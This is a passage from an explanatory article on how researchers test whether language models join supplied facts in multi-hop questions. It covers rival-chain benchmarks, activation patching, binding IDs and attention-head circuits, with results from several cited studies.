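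The small effect of the rivals is easier to explain, because the rival chains in *CRiT-QA* are designed to use different relations from the real one. If a question is about the company that distributed a film, for example, a rival might involve the company that advertised it. A model can reject that rival by matching the word "distributed", without following the bridge. The rivals in the birth-year test and in *ImplicitHop* use the same relations as the real chain, so they test composing better.

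*CRiT-QA* also has questions with more steps, and every model did worse on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 43.5 percent on two-step questions to 31.1 percent on four-step ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 44.9 to 40.7. But four-step questions also come with four rival chains instead of two, so the longer chain, the extra rivals or both could have caused the drops.

In either kind of test, it helps to sort the wrong answers by type. A model that returns the end of a rival chain, as Llama 2 did, has found the right type of answer but lost track of the bridge. A model that returns the bridge, such as "Paul Temsin", has made only the first match. A model whose output disputes the supplied facts may still have combined them correctly, so counting that as a failure to compose may underestimate the model.

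## Looking inside the model for the joining step

A model could get every question right in a test with rival chains and still never use the bridge. Suppose a tester always arranges the facts like this:

1. Omar Vance was born in the same year as Paul Temsin.
2. Nina Holt was born in the same year as Ruth Calder.
3. Paul Temsin was born in 1958.
4. Ruth Calder was born in 1990.

A model could find Omar Vance's birth year by looking for Paul Temsin in the other facts. It could also rely on position: Omar Vance comes first in his pair of sentences, so the model could return the first year in the other pair. Both methods give the same answer on every prompt with this layout, so a model's score can't show which one it used. Changing the order of the sentences would expose this shortcut, but testers can only block the shortcuts they have thought of. Researchers who have a model's weights can also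 look at what happens between the prompt and the answer.

### Activation patching

As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes. The two prompts below have different bridges.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
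|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Lena Orrick was born in 1971. | Ruth Calder was born in 1983. |
| Second sentence | Paul Temsin was born in 1958. | Paul Temsin was born in 1958. |
| Third sentence | Ruth Calder was born in 1990. | Lena Orrick was born in 1971. |
| Fourth sentence | Omar Vance was born in the same year as Paul Temsin. | Omar Vance was born in the same year as Ruth Calder. |
| Omar Vance's birth year | 1958 | 1983 |

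The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompt 2 and save the activations of one token at one layer, such as the last token before the answer.
2. Run the model on prompt 1, but replace the activations at the same place with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and record the answer.
4. Repeat this at other layers and tokens.

Ruth Calder has a different birth year and a different place in each prompt, so the answer shows what the patch carried over.

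| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The patch carried the bridge, Ruth Calder, and the model looked up her year in prompt 1. |
| 1971 | The patch carried the position of Ruth Calder's sentence, which came first in prompt 2. |
| 1983 | The patch carried the finished answer. |
| 1958 | The patch carried nothing that affects the answer from this point on. |
| Anything else | The patch disrupted the model. |

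An answer of 1990 or 1971 would be good evidence of a joining step, because the model must have used Ruth Calder to pick out a sentence before it read the year. An answer of 1958 wouldn't rule out joining, since the model may also store the bridge somewhere else. Patching the bridge's name in the fourth sentence at a very early layer is almost the same as editing the text, so it adds little to the tests in the previous section.

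Some patches change an answer only because they disturb the model. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), by the same team as the 2024 study, tested school arithmetic instead of supplied facts. The team copied activations from runs with written reasoning into runs where Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B had to answer immediately. At least one patch produced the right answer for over 99 percent of the problems, but the team tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, so each problem had many chances. When they replaced the activations in successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7 percent of those patches still produced the right answer. A tester therefore needs a random control, and should choose the layer and token on one set of questions and report results on another.

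Unlike patching, probing doesn't show whether a model uses a piece of information. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the bridge, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, that shows only that the information is there. This is a serious problem when the facts are in the prompt, because a probe can detect "Paul Temsin" from the tokens of his name whether or not the model joins any facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used both methods on a model trained to answer four-step questions. Probes showed where each bridge was readable, and patches that changed one bridge at a time showed how much the answer depended on it.

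### How models keep track of who goes with what

To use even one supplied fact, a model has to connect the right things to each other. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the 30-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA short prompts about people who live in different capitals, then asked which city one of them lives in. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand.

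They found that the model marks each pair with a kind of internal tag, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with Bob's tag. The researchers estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap them. These are the percentages of answers that still matched the original text:

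| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| The countries' | 0 | 3 |
| The people's | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes also worked on a version with three people, with 71 percent accuracy. The task's own tags gave 88 percent, and guessing would give 33 percent.

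Since the tags don't depend on particular names, they should also work for made-up ones, although Feng and Steinhardt didn't test any. A model could use a tag to find Tarin Goss in "The first female mayor of Velmora was Tarin Goss". This only requires looking up one fact, so a correct answer with a made-up name isn't evidence that the model combines facts. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which models used a different method instead of tags.

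Later work found that models use several methods at once. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In their main example, the first prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activations from the model's run on the second prompt into its run on the first.

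| Answer after the patch | What the copied activations pointed to |
|---|---|
| Jam | The second pair in the list, where Ann was in the second prompt |
| Ale | Whatever goes with Ann |
| Pie | The word "pie" itself |

Without a patch, all three methods lead to tea, so only patching can distinguish them. A longer prompt listed 20 groups of three linked items instead of four pairs. Position largely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers for groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. A formula that combined the three methods matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

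In tests with many rival chains, a model might find the right bridge but take the wrong year from a neighbouring sentence. Testers should check whether wrong answers tend to come from sentences next to the right one, because that would suggest trouble with retrieval more than with joining.

### Circuits for joining premises

Other researchers have looked for circuits, which are small sets of model components that do a task together. A circuit is necessary if the model does worse without it, and sufficient if the model does about as well when only the circuit works normally.

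Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 345 million parameters. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" to complete and checked whether it preferred C to B. To find the circuit, they changed the second B to a new letter, so the premises no longer shared a term, and then restored activations from the original prompt.

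Early in the network, some attention heads make B more likely because the first premise and the conclusion both begin "All A are". Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and a head in a later layer then makes B less likely. Further heads carry C to the end of the prompt, and the model predicts C.

This circuit uses the bridge, but may not follow it from one fact to the next. If the prompt also contained a rival chain, such as "All D are E. All E are F", lowering the probability of every repeated letter would leave C and F equally likely. Guo and colleagues' three-layer network was at a similar stage when it was guessing among end points. Kim and colleagues didn't include rival chains, so their results don't show whether GPT-2 can choose the right chain.

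The circuit was necessary and sufficient when the terms were letters, and it also worked with numbers and with rewordings such as "Each A is B". With real words it was still necessary, but it was sufficient only if the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." It was not sufficient with false premises like "All people are blond", apparently because other heads added what the model had learned about the world. The mechanism therefore works without familiar content, but familiar content can interfere with it, which is another reason to use invented names instead of altering real facts.

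GPT-2 Medium is also a weak reasoner. It answered 67 percent of this type of syllogism correctly, where guessing between two letters would score 50 percent. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four types on which the model scored at least 60 percent, but for only one of the other 11 types.

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of joining because its prompts contain a competing rule. A typical problem has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", followed by the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model must work out whether C is true. After four or six worked examples, it writes a short proof, which should begin with "A". To get that first letter right, it has to find the rule about C and then check which of that rule's conditions is true.

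In Gemma 2 9B, which got 83 percent of these proofs right, the researchers identified four groups of attention heads. The first finds the relevant rule, the second moves that information to where the answer begins, the third looks up the facts, and the fourth determines the letter. To test this circuit of 13 heads, they let it run normally and replaced every other head's activations with those from a prompt that asked about E. The model kept 94 percent of its normal preference for the right letter over the alternative. When they removed any one of the four groups, it kept at most 17 percent.

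This is some of the clearest evidence that a model of this size joins supplied statements in steps. The variables are single letters with no useful meaning, so the model can't recall the answer from memory. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B had similar but not identical circuits. The researchers also trained three-layer models that solved the task almost perfectly with a quite different procedure. These models mixed the steps together and had worked out part of the answer by the second layer.

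In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 11 logical rules, without letting the models write out any steps. A simple item states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks whether C is true. Two-step items require the model to work out another variable first. In all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. Putting the facts after the expression instead of before it did not change this sequence, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 87 to 74 percent.

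The evidence is much stronger for the Qwen models than for the others. In Qwen3 14B, disabling 64 heads that look up facts strongly pushed the model away from the right answers, while disabling 64 unrelated heads had almost no effect. In Mistral 7B, disabling unrelated heads also did a lot of damage. The researchers analysed only pairs of prompts where the model got both right. For Llama 3.1 8B, that was 38 percent of the pairs with the facts first. Guessing true or false independently for each prompt would get both right 25 percent of the time, so many of those pairs may be lucky guesses.

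### Following positions, following symbols and copying names

An attention head can attend to a particular position in the text or to a particular symbol. Researchers can tell which by rearranging the tokens. A head that keeps attending to the same position is positional, and one that follows the token to its new position is symbolic.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on two tasks of up to four steps. In the number task, each number says how many places to jump back. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair leads to an earlier pair that starts with that letter, much as "1812" leads from one Citibank fact to the other. The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, but the letter task needed only symbolic ones. Models could also solve the letter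 task on much longer inputs than the number task.

A symbolic head doesn't depend on what a symbol means, so in principle it could follow "Velmora" as easily as "New York City". One such match is enough to copy a nonsense name out of fact 2 without combining the facts. However, the letters in this experiment were familiar from training, so the results don't show that the heads would also work for new strings.

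Work on pattern completion suggests the same. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found early heads in Llama 3 70B that represent a token by its relation to other tokens, such as whether it repeats an earlier one. Later heads continue the pattern in this abstract form, and still later ones retrieve the actual token. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found heads of the first type in a model trained for the study, and confirmed their role by patching between prompts with different patterns. Heads of this type could help a model recognise that the same made-up name appears in two facts, but neither study tested whether models use them to join facts.

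A model can also find the right name without reproducing it exactly. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3 8B prompts such as "einstein is my friend" and asked who the friend was. Two groups of layers in the second half of the model did most of the copying. The researchers then blocked attention to the name from the other words in the prompt, but not from the position that produces the answer. Almost half the time, the model now gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell".

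The model could evidently identify a famous person without copying the exact word. That wouldn't work for "nkisdni", which has no other form. LLaMA 2 may therefore have lost points on nonsense answers because it found the right place in the facts but couldn't reproduce the string. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it used a different model and real names of one or two tokens.

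### Patching the bridge when the names are nonsense

One study has patched the bridge in facts about invented things. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models facts of the form "The r of X is Y", where X and Y were made-up words. Each question needed two to six facts, and the prompt also contained irrelevant ones. The models had to write down every step before answering. For each step, the researchers worked out in advance what the final answer should become if that step had led to a different word. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

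| What the researchers changed | Answers that switched to the predicted word |
|---|---|
| The text of a written step | 88.2% |
| The activations for a fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The activations for a written step | 76.9% |
| The activations at a random place | 11.3% |

The model therefore usually relied on the steps it had written, even though every name was unfamiliar. But the figures are less direct evidence about bridges than they appear. The 76.9 percent comes from 851 patches in at most 224 usable runs, which is too many unless the last step of each chain is included. The word in the last step is the answer, so a switch there only shows that the model copied its own last line. On two-step questions, the last step is half of the steps. Separate results for the earlier steps would be more useful.

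The smaller Qwen3 1.7B relied less on its written steps. Patches switched 68 percent of its answers on two-step questions and 30 percent on six-step ones, but fewer than half of its runs were usable. Neither model had to join the facts without writing out its steps. Other experiments, including those in *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), have patched bridges that models recalled from memory without writing them down, but they don't show how a model uses facts in the prompt.

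Nearly all of this work uses short, rigid templates, partly because patching requires two prompts that match almost word for word. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives another reason. Question sets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue supply paragraphs about real things, so a model can combine reading with memory, and it's hard to tell whether a circuit serves reading or recall. *Read the Route* (2026) does provide some evidence from natural text. It reports that eight of a model's 1,152 heads identify which person or thing a description in a multi-hop question refers to. The model depended on these heads, while disabling eight random ones lowered its score by at most 4 points.

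The models are also small by current standards. The largest in these experiments has 72 billion parameters, and outsiders can't patch the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because their weights aren't public. Even in the models that researchers have examined, the known circuits explain only particular tasks, and often only the questions that the model gets right.

No one appears to have patched the bridge in facts whose words were shuffled, or in LLaMA 2 or Flan-T5 on the 2024 questions. The shuffling experiment would be fairly simple with one-word invented names and a rival chain. A tester could save the bridge's activations from a prompt with intact facts and copy them into a prompt with shuffled ones. If the answer switched to the rival's about as often as it does between two intact prompts, the model would be using the bridge in much the same way despite the shuffling.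 If the answer rarely switched but the model still answered the shuffled questions correctly, it would probably be handling shuffled facts in some other way.
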